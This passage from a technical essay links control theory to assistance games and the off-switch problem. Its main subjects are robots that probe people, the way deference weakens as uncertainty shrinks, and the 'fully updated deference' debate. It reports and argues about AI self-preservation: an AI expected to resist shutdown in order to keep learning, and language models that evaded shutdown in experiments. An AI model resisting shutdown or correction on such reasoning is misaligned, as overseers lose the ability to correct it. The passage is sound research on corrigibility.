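Haimin Hu and Jaime Fisac made the connection with control theory explicit in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, which cites Feldbaum's first paper. They classify the method of Sadigh and colleagues as explicit dual control, because it adds a term for gathering information to the car's ordinary objective. In the version that Hu and Fisac tested, each planned step earns a bonus of

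$$\lambda\,[H(b_k) - H(b_{k+1})],$$

where $b_k$ is the car's belief about the driver at step $k$, $H$ is its entropy and $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer must choose.

One value of $\lambda$ may not suit every situation. Suppose a nudge lowers the car's reward by 0.2 and reveals whether a driver is attentive or distracted. The two are equally likely at first, so the nudge removes one bit of entropy. Merging is worth 1 in front of an attentive driver and −3 in front of a distracted one, while staying put is worth 0. Without the nudge, merging has an expected value of −1, so the car stays put. With the nudge, the car merges half the time, and its expected value is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Now suppose the car is about to leave the road and would not merge whatever the nudge revealed. Nudging would then only lower its reward by 0.2. If a planner values information only through the bonus, it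 nudges in both situations when $\lambda$ is above 0.2 and in neither when $\lambda$ is below 0.2, so no value of $\lambda$ gives the right answer in both.

### Planning without a bonus

Hu and Fisac proposed implicit dual control as an alternative. In their example, a car must estimate how focused a human driver is and which lane the driver prefers. A focused driver makes room when the car tries to merge, but a distracted one does not. They also assume drivers are noisily rational, like the human in the second version of the off-switch game.

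The planner builds a scenario tree:

1. It starts from the current positions of the vehicles and the current belief about the driver.
2. For each of the next few steps, it draws sample values of the driver's hidden traits and of the random disturbances. Each sample starts a branch with its own future positions and its own updated belief.
3. After these steps it stops branching and plans the rest of each branch without expecting to learn anything more from observation.
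4. It chooses the inputs on all the branches together, so as to minimise their average cost weighted by probability. The car carries out only the first input, then plans again.

In an ordinary scenario tree, the branches are fixed while the planner searches, but here the samples and their probabilities change with the planned inputs. If a manoeuvre would distinguish left-lane drivers from right-lane drivers, it leads to branches where the car is more certain which kind it faces and can make better choices. The manoeuvre is worthwhile only if the benefit of those choices outweighs its drawbacks. The tree has to stay short because, with four samples per step, two branching steps give 16 branches and six would give 4,096. Hu and Fisac illustrate the method with two branching steps followed by four without branching.

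The resulting policy provably has a dual effect, which means only that the car's inputs can change its later uncertainty. This guarantee is weak because it does not ensure that the car probes by the right amount, as an exact solution would.

The simulations compared five planners, all with the same method for inferring the driver's traits:

| Planner | How it handles learning | Seconds to plan a step, one person | Seconds, three people |
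|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual control | Plans for what its inputs will reveal | 0.478 | 4.03 |
| Explicit dual control | Adds a bonus for information | 0.481 | 4.17 |
| Non-dual scenario tree | Allows for uncertainty but expects no observations to reduce it | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Certainty equivalence | Treats the best estimate as true | 0.333 | 0.775 |
| Strategy alignment | Infers which strategy the person is following, then matches it | 1.92 | 19.3 |

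Hu and Fisac ran each setting of each planner 100 times on the highway problem and again at an intersection without traffic lights, recording the total cost and how often the car crashed. The implicit planner crashed in fewer than 15% of runs even at its least cautious setting. On the highway, the explicit planner also had a low collision rate, but its cost was consistently higher. The two dual planners balanced cost and collisions better than the other three.

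In one highway run, the implicit planner approached the other vehicle along the centre of the road, which gave it a better estimate of the driver's preferred lane. When that preference switched six seconds in, its car turned sharply and avoided a crash. All three non-dual planners crashed. The explicit planner learned quickly at first but missed a more efficient way past on the right. In another run, the implicit planner overtook within six seconds, while strategy alignment left its car stuck behind for all ten seconds of the simulation because it never discovered that the driver was willing to make room. The cautious controller that turns off similarly fails to learn what it needs to know.

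These results have two large limitations. First, Hu and Fisac simulated the human drivers with the same game-theoretic method that the planner used to model them, so the tests provide little evidence about how a car would perform if its model of people were wrong. Second, each simulated step lasted 0.2 seconds, and only the non-dual tree finished planning within that time on a desktop computer running MATLAB.

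### Testing people instead of asking them

In the driving experiments, a robot can learn about people by provoking a reaction, without asking them anything or giving them a decision to make. The driver in the next lane may not know that the car is testing them. The off-switch game leaves out this way of learning.

Other researchers have since developed both approaches. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also found that probing improved on passive learning in driving simulations, though it describes its probing objective as heuristic and suggests learning a better one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares its method with a planner based on that of Sadigh and colleagues, and warns that this planner may spend too long on situations it is unsure about, even when they are unlikely to reveal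 the person's goal.

By contrast, the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair for which it expects the answer to give the most information about her reward function. But if none of the possible answers would change what the robot does, the question has no value in the off-switch game's sense.

A test can replace a question in the tidying example, where the pile is 70% likely to be rubbish and asking the owner is worth 2.8. Suppose the robot instead carries the pile slowly towards the bin and watches her. If the papers are her notes, there is a 90% chance that she notices and objects, and if they are rubbish she never does. The test is worth

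$$0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 6 = 2.62.$$

Asking the owner is better than running the test if interrupting her does not lower the payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.5, asking is worth only 2.3 and the robot prefers the test. The owner keeps a veto, but only while she is paying attention, because the robot then treats her silence as permission. An incentive to learn is therefore not enough to ensure that she makes the decision.

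The cars also differ from the off-switch robot in what they are uncertain about. Hu and Fisac's car has a fixed, known cost function and learns about the driver to lower that cost. It would therefore have the same reason to resist being switched off as the coffee robot in the first section, however skilfully it probed. Hu and Fisac suggest that later work could give the robot altruistic aims in cooperative settings. Probing leads to deference only if the robot is learning about its own objective and the human's decision is the best evidence it can get.

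### Solving larger assistance games

Hu and Fisac's driver has only a few hidden traits, whereas *AssistanceZero* uses a Minecraft building game with $10^{400}$ possible goals. Even with perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, an assistant would need about 1,330 of them to identify the goal if all were equally likely. A realistic assistant has to rely on some structure in the goals and learn from what the person builds. The paper draws on methods that computers use to master board games and poker, and on research into modelling human behaviour, instead of the approximations that control engineers developed for dual control.

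*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, from July 2026, is more theoretical. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant then responds, having seen her action but not her preference. The paper describes the human's action as both a way to earn reward and a signal, and treats the tension between the two as the core of the problem. This is Feldbaum's conflict, but here the human faces it.

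The paper measures success by assistance regret,

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}).$$

The first sum is the reward from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second is the reward the players earned. Searching for the best pair directly is impractical because even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give $5^{15}$ pairs, or about 30 billion.

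The algorithms run in polynomial time and reach $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, so in the long run the players earn at least about 63% as much as the best pair. No polynomial-time algorithm can do better unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code linking sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

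The method works by making the human predictable. She rarely changes her policy, and the assistant keeps up with each change. But the guarantee holds only if she follows the algorithm, which means computing a joint plan for both players and carrying out her half. Few people would choose their actions that way. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant's actions do not change her preferences. Like the 2016 paper, this one acknowledges control theorists for their work on teams.

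### Does alignment need control theory?

Perrier (2025) argues in the position paper *Out of Control* that formal optimal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much alignment research reports hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, whereas control theory offers proofs of stability and limits on the effects of error. Perrier also divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, and wants researchers to specify which layer each safety measure acts on and how it affects the others.

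A toy example shows the kind of analysis that Perrier has in mind. A model's weights $w_t$ change during training according to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the update and $\xi_t$ is noise. A safety measure such as a toxicity score is $y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$, where $c$ is known and $v_t$ is more noise. The aim is to keep $y_t$ near a target $y^*$. The best controller estimates the weights from the scores and then acts as though the estimate were exact.

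This is a linear system with known coefficients, the textbook case with no dual effect. If $c$ were unknown, each update would also provide information about how the weights affect the score, making this a dual control problem. Perrier discusses adaptive, stochastic and robust methods at length, but the example omits the difficulty Feldbaum set out to solve.

Perrier answers several objections, including the complaint that language models are too complex for control theory. Perrier replies that engineers already use approximate models with short planning horizons, and that even rough models can give useful safety limits. This is a reasonable answer to that complaint, but a more damaging objection is that a controller needs a target and a way to measure how far the system is from it. People cannot specify human values precisely or reliably measure how far a system is from them, and feedback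 cannot correct an error that the sensor does not detect. If people could specify the target and measure the distance, they could train the model towards the target directly and would have much less need of a sophisticated controller.

Perrier's closest answer concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. Perrier replies that this problem affects every method that optimises an objective, and that control theory at least has tools for dealing with uncertain models and adversaries. Both points are true, but those tools only protect against errors within a specified range. They could keep a model's toxicity score below its limit despite noisy training while the model still does harm that the score does not measure. Assistance games try to address this by treating the target as unknown and people's choices as evidence about it, so their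 success depends on how well the robot understands those choices.

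## What happens to deference once the uncertainty is gone?

Caution, probing and deference all depend on uncertainty, and an agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. That is the purpose of learning in a controller, but it could be a problem in a robot with an off switch, because uncertainty was the robot's reason for not disabling the switch.

### How exploration ends in control

A controller becomes less cautious as it learns. In the earlier example with an unknown gain, the cautious input goes from −0.4 at a variance of 1 to −1.92 at a variance of 0.01, close to the certainty-equivalent −2. Probing also stops once the controller knows the gain, because no input can teach it more about the gain.

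Exploration can end well before the controller reaches certainty. Iannelli, Khosravi and Smith (2019), in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem*, designed controllers that had to run a simulated plant for 100 steps. The plant had three state variables and two inputs, and the input at each step was

$$u_t = K_t x_t + e_t,$$

where $K_t$ is a matrix of feedback gains and $e_t$ is a random test signal. The design starts from estimates of the plant's coefficients and a set of values that contains the true ones with 95% probability. It then looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost over that set, allowing for the fact that new data will shrink the set.

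The resulting controller explored for about 20 steps by altering its feedback gains, with almost no random signal. It used the other 80 steps purely for control. On a second plant, which was closer to instability and harder to control, it also used the random signal, but again only early on.

Iannelli and colleagues compared the dual controller with two designs that had no reason to explore. One treated the estimates as exact. The other allowed for uncertainty but assumed that no data would reduce it, so exploring would have worsened performance for no benefit. The dual controller stopped exploring while it was still uncertain, because the benefit of learning more no longer outweighed the performance lost by exploring.

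In a simpler experiment, Iannelli and colleagues applied random inputs for a fixed time, fitted a model to the responses, and then controlled the plant as though the model were exact. Switching later gave a better model but less time to use it. The best time to switch depended on the plant itself, which is still unknown when that time has to be chosen.

### How much human error the robot will tolerate

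In the off-switch game, let the robot's belief about $U$ be normal with mean 1, and suppose that the human picks the wrong option with probability $\epsilon$, however much is at stake. If she never erred, deferring would beat acting at once by $E[\max(-U,0)]$, the expected harm that she prevents. Each error loses $|U|$, whether she blocks a good action or allows a bad one. So

$$\Delta = E[\max(-U,0)] - \epsilon\,E|U|,$$

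and the robot defers only if

$$\epsilon < \frac{E[\max(-U,0)]}{E|U|}.$$

As the belief narrows, the top of this fraction goes to zero while the bottom goes to 1:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Expected harm a perfect human would prevent | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
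| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 0.0002%, or two in a million |

The robot's tolerance for human error shrinks much faster than its uncertainty. Halving the standard deviation from 2 to 1 divides the tolerance by about three, but halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 divides it by more than 2,000. The uncertainty could fall this far quickly. Suppose the robot could watch its owner and obtain independent estimates of $U$ that average 1, each with a standard error of 1. Four estimates would bring the standard deviation from 2 down to about 0.5, and 16 would bring it to about 0.25. The robot would then tolerate only about two errors in a million decisions, and no human supervisor is that reliable.

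As in Neth's hotel example, these figures depend heavily on the assumption of a constant error rate. With a noisily rational human, the robot defers when $\beta$ is at most $\sigma^2/2$. This threshold falls from 2 to about 0.03 over the same range, a factor of 64, compared with more than 100,000 under a constant error rate. A person with $\beta = 0.03$ would still allow an action worth −0.1 about 3% of the time. The robot still defers to her because she would almost never block an action worth 1, and by this stage it expects nearly every action to be worth about that much.

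If the human never errs, a robot that is certain of $U$ is indifferent to its off switch, so almost anything could give it a reason to keep or disable the switch. If disabling the switch lowers the payoff by 0.02, as it did for the coffee robot, a robot that knows $U = 1$ leaves the switch alone when it thinks the human errs less than 2% of the time and disables it when it thinks the human errs more often.

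The need for uncertainty is not specific to the 2016 model. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that uncertainty is also needed in their signalling game, under two different models of human error. A standard neural network that outputs a single best guess would not be enough, because it does not model its own uncertainty.

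### A robot that learns to disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) follow a robot through many decisions and measure how its obedience changes as it learns. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. An action's reward is $\theta^\top\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the action's features and $\theta$, which only the human knows, gives the weight she puts on each. She is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one for her.

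Milli and colleagues compare a robot that obeys every order with one that estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best according to its estimate. Every round brings a new situation that does not depend on the robot's earlier actions, and the robot hears an order whether or not it obeyed the last one, so it never has to obey in order to learn. They chose this set-up partly because it removes any conflict between exploring and performing well.

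A robot that acts on the mean of its belief about $\theta$ provably never does worse, on average, in any round than a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. If the first robot's estimate converges to the true $\theta$, it eventually follows the human's orders only when they are the best ones.

Suppose an owner orders tea or coffee every morning, that tea is worth 2 more to her, and that $\beta = 2$. She orders coffee by mistake 27% of the time. Once the robot is sure that she prefers tea, it brings tea every morning. It then obeys only the 73% of her orders that are for tea, and she gains 0.54 a day more on average than she would with an obedient robot. The model doesn't allow for her sometimes preferring coffee, because $\theta$ never changes and any departure from it counts as an error.

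The simulations used 10 actions with 10 features each, and $\beta$ was 2. The robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $\theta$ under which the orders it had heard were most probable. It got more reward than the obedient robot, and it obeyed less and less until it followed only the best orders. With a more error-prone human, the eventual gain was larger because there were more errors to correct, but it came more slowly because her orders were less informative.

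This robot is very obedient at first. It carries out its first order if any value of $\theta$ could make that action the best one. Milli and colleagues prove that no other robot that acts on an estimate of $\theta$ is more obedient to the first order. A robot with a strong prior, by contrast, might override its owner immediately.

Milli and colleagues gave a robot wrong lists of features. With irrelevant features added, it obeyed more than it would have with the right list, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. With relevant features missing, it obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. One remedy is for the robot to obey the first ten orders regardless, while checking what share of them it would have chosen to follow if each had been the only order it had heard. If that share is not close to 100%, the robot probably has the wrong features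 and should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### The sixth option

The robot in that experiment starts to disobey only after it has learned. A robot that can plan ahead might have a reason to resist earlier, if it expects to learn later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise this objection to assistance games. The standard statement is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*.

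An AI thinks that one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$, is the right one, and at first gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly the best for all three. The AI also believes that humans act on the right function, meaning that they would do fairly well by it if left to themselves. When the AI leans towards $U_1$ and starts to act on it, its programmers walk towards the shutdown button, so it infers that $U_1$ is wrong and that $U_2$ and $U_3$ are now equally likely.

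Suppose optimising the right function is worth 100 and optimising the wrong one is worth 0. The best compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ is worth 55 whichever of the two is right, and the humans would achieve 60 without the AI.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue with $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$ | 50 |
| Switch to $U_3$ | 50 |
| Pursue the best compromise | 55 |
| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 60 |

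With only these five options, the AI shuts down willingly because the humans know what to aim for and it doesn't, even though it is a much better optimiser. It might not shut down if compromise were easy. If $U_2$ counted paperclips and $U_3$ counted staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better than anything humans would do. But the more candidates there are, and the more they conflict, the worse any compromise becomes and the better shutdown looks.

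The objection is that the AI has a sixth option. It can avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can about which function is right, and then optimise that one. If investigating lowers the payoff by 10 and identifies the right function 90% of the time, this option has an expected value of $0.9 \times 100 - 10 = 80$, which is higher than the value of shutting down. The AI therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects to learn enough.

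Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the argument with a dark joke. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. The humans argue that it should let them shut it down, because whatever they make instead will at least be the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. When they answer red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

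Designers might try to block the sixth option by having the AI believe that no observation could tell it which function is right. Arbital points out that this undermines the reason for deferring. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the right function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. If people would behave the same way whichever function was right, and this behaviour scored fairly well on all the functions, the AI could probably find something that scored even better on all of them.

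Some uncertainty might really be beyond the reach of any evidence. The AI would then have no use for it. It would average over the remaining possibilities and act on the fixed function

$$U_\Delta = \sum_i p_i U_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the final probability of $U_i$. The robot that made paperclips and staples did the same in its second phase, when it acted on the mean of its belief. An AI can therefore stop deferring without ever becoming certain, just as the dual controller stopped exploring while its model was still uncertain.

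Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI of this kind would be no easier to shut down than one given its final utility function from the start. It would also resist changes to its prior, since these would alter what it eventually learned to want. This resistance would do no harm if the final function matched what people really want. But according to Arbital, as of 2017 no formal proposal could be relied on to produce that match.

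The off-switch game gives a simple version of the sixth option. Suppose the robot's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and that it can find out $U$ for itself, without the human, at a cost of $k$. Learning alone is worth $1.396 - k$. Deferring to a human who errs with probability $\epsilon$ is worth $1.396 - 1.79\epsilon$. The robot therefore prefers to learn alone when

$$k < 1.79\,\epsilon.$$

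If the human is wrong 5% of the time, the robot will accept a loss of up to about 0.09 to avoid depending on her, but it will accept no loss if she is never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues foresaw this possibility in 2016.

### Does a robot that has learned correctly need to defer?

Part of the objection's force comes from assuming that all three candidate functions are wrong. If the right function is among them, the AI resists shutdown because it expects to do better by that function than the humans would. Shutting it down would then be bad for the humans by their own standards, unless the AI has made an ordinary mistake, and more capable systems should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, fully updated deference is just a combination of two other problems: a prior that leaves out the right function, and the difficulty of keeping a powerful system's beliefs accurate when developers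 select for capability.

The error-tolerance figures support this reply as long as the robot's belief is accurate. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a robot that never asks loses an expected 0.0000018 per decision compared with one that defers to a perfect human. If it defers to a human who is wrong 1% of the time, it loses about 0.01 per decision. Supervising the robot would therefore lower the human's own expected payoff thousands of times more than leaving it unsupervised.

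Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also denies that resisting shutdown is always a fault, since the desirable behaviour may vary with the circumstances. Arguments about existential risk depend on whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. An AI whose goals include human welfare would have a strong reason not to resist then, because the catastrophe would defeat those goals.

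However, many researchers wanted AI systems that accept shutdown precisely because they doubted that anyone could get an AI's values right. If the AI accepts correction only when it has learned the right values, it will reject correction when its values are wrong, which is when correction is needed. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because what the AI counts as a mistake depends partly on the rule it uses to infer values from evidence. If that rule is wrong, the AI can apply it perfectly and still learn the wrong values.

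Designers therefore still need a learning rule that would give the right answer with unlimited data, even if the AI is uncertain about its reward. But there is a reasonable case for reward uncertainty as a stopgap. If an AI will take a long time to learn all it can from the evidence, it may defer throughout the period when people most need to correct it, and research on human judgement may improve the learning rule in the meantime. Designers could also train the AI as far as possible, examine the preferences it had learned, and only then deploy it with whatever uncertainty was left.

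Another reply is that the objection asks for something impossible, because no rational agent could let people change its mind indefinitely without ever concluding that they were confused. A good Bayesian would stop deferring to people only after they had made many unreasonable demands, and it would still take a serious alarm seriously. If the AI had put the chance of people trying to shut it down at one in a billion, an attempt would carry about 30 bits of information, and the AI ought to suspect that it had missed a hypothesis and look for it. But Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses the agent already has, so designers would have to build in the ability to add new ones.

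A robot that has learned correctly would also know whether people want to make the final decision. Suppose that bypassing the human lowers the payoff by $h$ because she minds, a penalty that the basic game leaves out. A robot that is certain the action is worth 1 will then defer whenever $\epsilon$ is less than $h$, even though it has nothing to learn from her. Benavoli and colleagues in effect make $h$ infinite by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can justify evading it.

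Some evidence suggests that clearer wishes make AI systems easier to shut down. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a follow-up, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply and, separately, by explaining the reason for the shutdown.

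The experiment suggests that removing uncertainty about whether people really mean a shutdown request can make an AI more willing to stop. It is not a test of the off-switch theory, because these models do not maximise a payoff under an explicit belief about what people want. Also, nothing harmful depended on the outcome.

### Russell and Yudkowsky

Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which promotes assistance games. Alexander's article includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the MIRI objection.

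Russell replies that the off-switch argument also applies to the sixth option, "keep running and observe", because it is just another action the AI could propose. If the AI is absolutely sure that observing is harmless, there is nothing to worry about. If it isn't sure, perhaps because it would be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask first. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He argues that the AI can foresee that point and will protect itself in the meantime.

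Russell's reply works if the human is perfectly rational, since a robot then never loses by asking. But in Arbital's example, the AI expects the humans to do only fairly well as measured by the right function, so it already regards them as fallible. Whether it asks permission depends on how likely it thinks they are to stop it by mistake. The sixth option is most dangerous when the AI is confident that its investigation will be worthwhile and thinks the humans might panic.

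Russell also objects to the prior, because an AI could end up certain that people want a universe full of paperclips only if its designers had ruled out nearly everything else in advance. Russell describes an AI that starts with a weak prior and gradually converges, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Even if the prior excluded the true function, the AI might settle on one so close to it that people got 99.9% of the best possible outcome. In the numerical example, they would get 99.9 instead of the 60 they could achieve alone.

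Yudkowsky doubts that the AI would get anywhere near that close. MIRI worries that, under any learning rule people currently know how to state, the AI will stop looking for evidence while the mean of its belief is still far from what people value. Maximising that mean would then destroy everything people care about.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it helps to have an AI search for human values instead of having its designers write them down. Russell considers this real progress and compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but it is easy to write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so this could be progress towards an AI that people never need to correct. But he thinks it would not make a flawed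 AI correctable, because if the designers got one line of the rule wrong, the AI would not let them fix it.

It is also unclear whether anyone could build such an AI. Alexander argues that deep learning has no natural place for uncertainty about a reward function. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods, and points out that AlphaZero, the game-playing program, relies on an old-fashioned search tree. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to optimise a human's utility function. Getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem.

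Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux between Russell and Yudkowsky as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing could correct. Russell's position makes sense if this couldn't happen, and Yudkowsky's if it could. The off-switch game can't settle the question because it assumes that the robot's belief is accurate.

### Facts the robot still lacks

Being certain about someone's preferences is different from being certain about the world. A controller with perfectly known parameters still needs its sensors. When the coefficients of a linear plant are known, as Iannelli and colleagues note, the best input is still a function of the measured state. Consider the plant

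$$y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + e(t),$$

where the gain is known to be 1, the noise has variance 1, and $y$ starts at zero. A controller that measures $y$ can cancel the error at every step, which keeps the average squared error at 1. Without a sensor it can do nothing useful, and the average squared error reaches 10 after ten steps and 100 after a hundred.

A robot can similarly know exactly what its owner wants and still not know whether its plan would achieve it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their footnote. The formula for $\Delta$ is the same for both kinds of ignorance. In the tidying example, the robot may know precisely how much its owner values her notes and dislikes clutter, but if it is 70% sure that a pile is rubbish, asking her is still worth 1.8.

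The robot also keeps meeting new facts it doesn't know, whereas it has to learn fixed preferences only once. In the repeated game with a single unchanging $U$, one answer from a rational human was enough for every later period. But there will be a new pile of papers on the desk tomorrow, and the robot will gain by asking about that one too, so it could keep consulting people long after it had learned their tastes. This effect is only as strong as people's advantage in information, though. If the robot can read the papers itself and becomes 99% sure that they are rubbish, the value of asking falls to 0.06.

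Ignorance of facts gives the robot a reason to listen to the human, but not necessarily to obey her. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant knows how good every outcome is for the user, but not which version of the operating system she has. If she can tell it the version number, it can run the code when the code matches her version and do nothing otherwise. This gives an average payoff of 2, the most that the pair can achieve, and she never has to approve anything. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the human can communicate everything she has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never defers.

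Naming the type of code and letting her decide is also worth 2, but only if she always decides correctly. If she picked the wrong option 5% of the time, the average would fall to 1.825. An assistant that trusted her to read out a version number but not to make the decision would therefore prefer to decide for itself.

The off switch is still useful when the human knows something she can't put into words or has no time to explain, because pressing it may be the only way to convey that information. But a robot that is free to choose will treat the press as evidence and weigh it against everything else it knows. For example, when the hoarder says no, the probability that the pile is rubbish falls only from 70% to 62%. Throwing the pile out is the better choice above 60%, so the robot does so even after taking her answer fully into account.

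## Can a robot become certain of the wrong thing?

A robot's incentive to defer depends on its own belief, so one with a false belief can calculate that it should ignore its owner.

A learner can reach a false belief even with a correct model, because its actions determine what data it sees, and those data may not distinguish the truth from the alternatives. It can also start from a wrong model, for example because a programmer made a mistake in the reward function. More varied data helps a learner whose model is correct but may only make a learner with a wrong model more confident.

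### A false model that fits the data

Consider the plant

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t),$$

where $w$ is noise and the controller knows neither $a$ nor $b$. If the controller settles on the feedback $u = -kx$, the plant becomes

$$x(t+1) = (a - bk)\,x(t) + w(t).$$

The input is now always the same multiple of the state, so we can identify $a - bk$ from the data but not $a$ and $b$ separately. Engineers call this closed-loop identification. According to *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018), we can't learn more than this by observing the state under a fixed linear feedback.

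Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the noise has variance 1, and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. The best gain $k$ is 0.618, which gives an average cost of 1.618. Now suppose the controller has settled on the estimates $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$. The best gain for those values is 0.5, so the controller uses it. It predicts that each state will be $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ times the last one, plus noise. The true factor, $1 - 0.5$, is also 0.5. The average cost is 1.667, as the controller predicted, so it gets no sign that another gain would be better.

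That mistake raises the cost by only 3%, but others are worse. If the controller estimates $a$ at about 0.817 and $b$ at about 0.087, it treats its input as having almost no effect and uses a gain of only 0.2. The state is then multiplied by 0.8 at each step, again as predicted, and the average cost is 2.889, or 79% above the minimum. Strong inputs are wasteful under these estimates, so the controller never applies one that would reveal the error.

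Van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, distinguishes three systems. The "real" system is the true plant with the controller in use, and the "imaginary" system is the estimated plant with that same controller. Good estimation makes the outputs of these two systems statistically identical. The "ideal" system is the true plant with the controller an engineer would design if the plant were known. In the paper's first example, the control cost is 1.667 for both the real and imaginary systems and 1.618 for the ideal one.

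### Why the objective matters

The trap in these examples exists because the objective penalizes inputs. Minimum-variance control has no such penalty and aims only to keep the output close to its target. The best gain is then $a/b$, which cancels the effect of the current state and leaves only noise.

A controller with estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ uses the gain $\hat a/\hat b$ and predicts that each state will be pure noise. That prediction is right only if $\hat a/\hat b$ equals $a/b$, in which case the gain is right too. If the controller estimated $a$ and $b$ as 2 when both were 1, it would never detect the mistake, but the mistake would do no harm. If it estimated them as 0.8 and 0.6, it would use a gain of 1.33. Each state would then average −1/3 of the one before, and the data would reveal the error.

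Linear-quadratic control, which also penalises inputs, lacks this protection. The controller has to compare its gain with others it isn't using, and its data may not show how those would perform. Van Schuppen found that when the controller can observe the plant's state, matching the real and imaginary systems does not guarantee ideal performance under a linear-quadratic objective. It does under pole placement, where the designer specifies how quickly disturbances should die out. Van Schuppen proved the guarantee for minimum-variance control even when the controller observes only part of the state.

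Regret is the total cost a controller incurs above what the best controller would have incurred. The controller stuck at a gain of 0.5 adds about 0.049 to its regret per step, or 49,000 over a million steps. In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) consider plants where every error that is invisible under optimal feedback is also harmless. They prove that a certainty-equivalent controller with a short initial exploration phase then has an expected regret that grows no faster than $\log^2 T$ over $T$ steps. This guarantee requires rough bounds on the plant's parameters and a controller that is known to be stabilising at the start. Near a plant where some invisible error is harmful, no controller can guarantee better than $\sqrt T$ in the worst case. For a million steps, $\log^2 T$ is about 190 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, before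 multiplying by constants that depend on the plant.

### Stopping before finding the truth

Economists reached the same problem by asking how a shop should set prices. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller as a gambler choosing between slot machines. As Keskin and Zeevi (2017) recount in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Rothschild found that a seller who experiments optimally, but values future profit less than present profit, need not eventually identify the best price, and he called this incomplete learning.

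For example, a shop might earn 1 a day at its usual price. A new price would earn 3 a day with probability 4% and nothing otherwise, and one day's trial would reveal which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trial would on average lose 0.88 on the first day and gain $0.04 \times 2 \times 9 = 0.72$ afterwards, so the shop never runs it. In the 4% of cases where the new price is better, the shop forever earns a third of what it could, even though its decision was optimal given what it knew.

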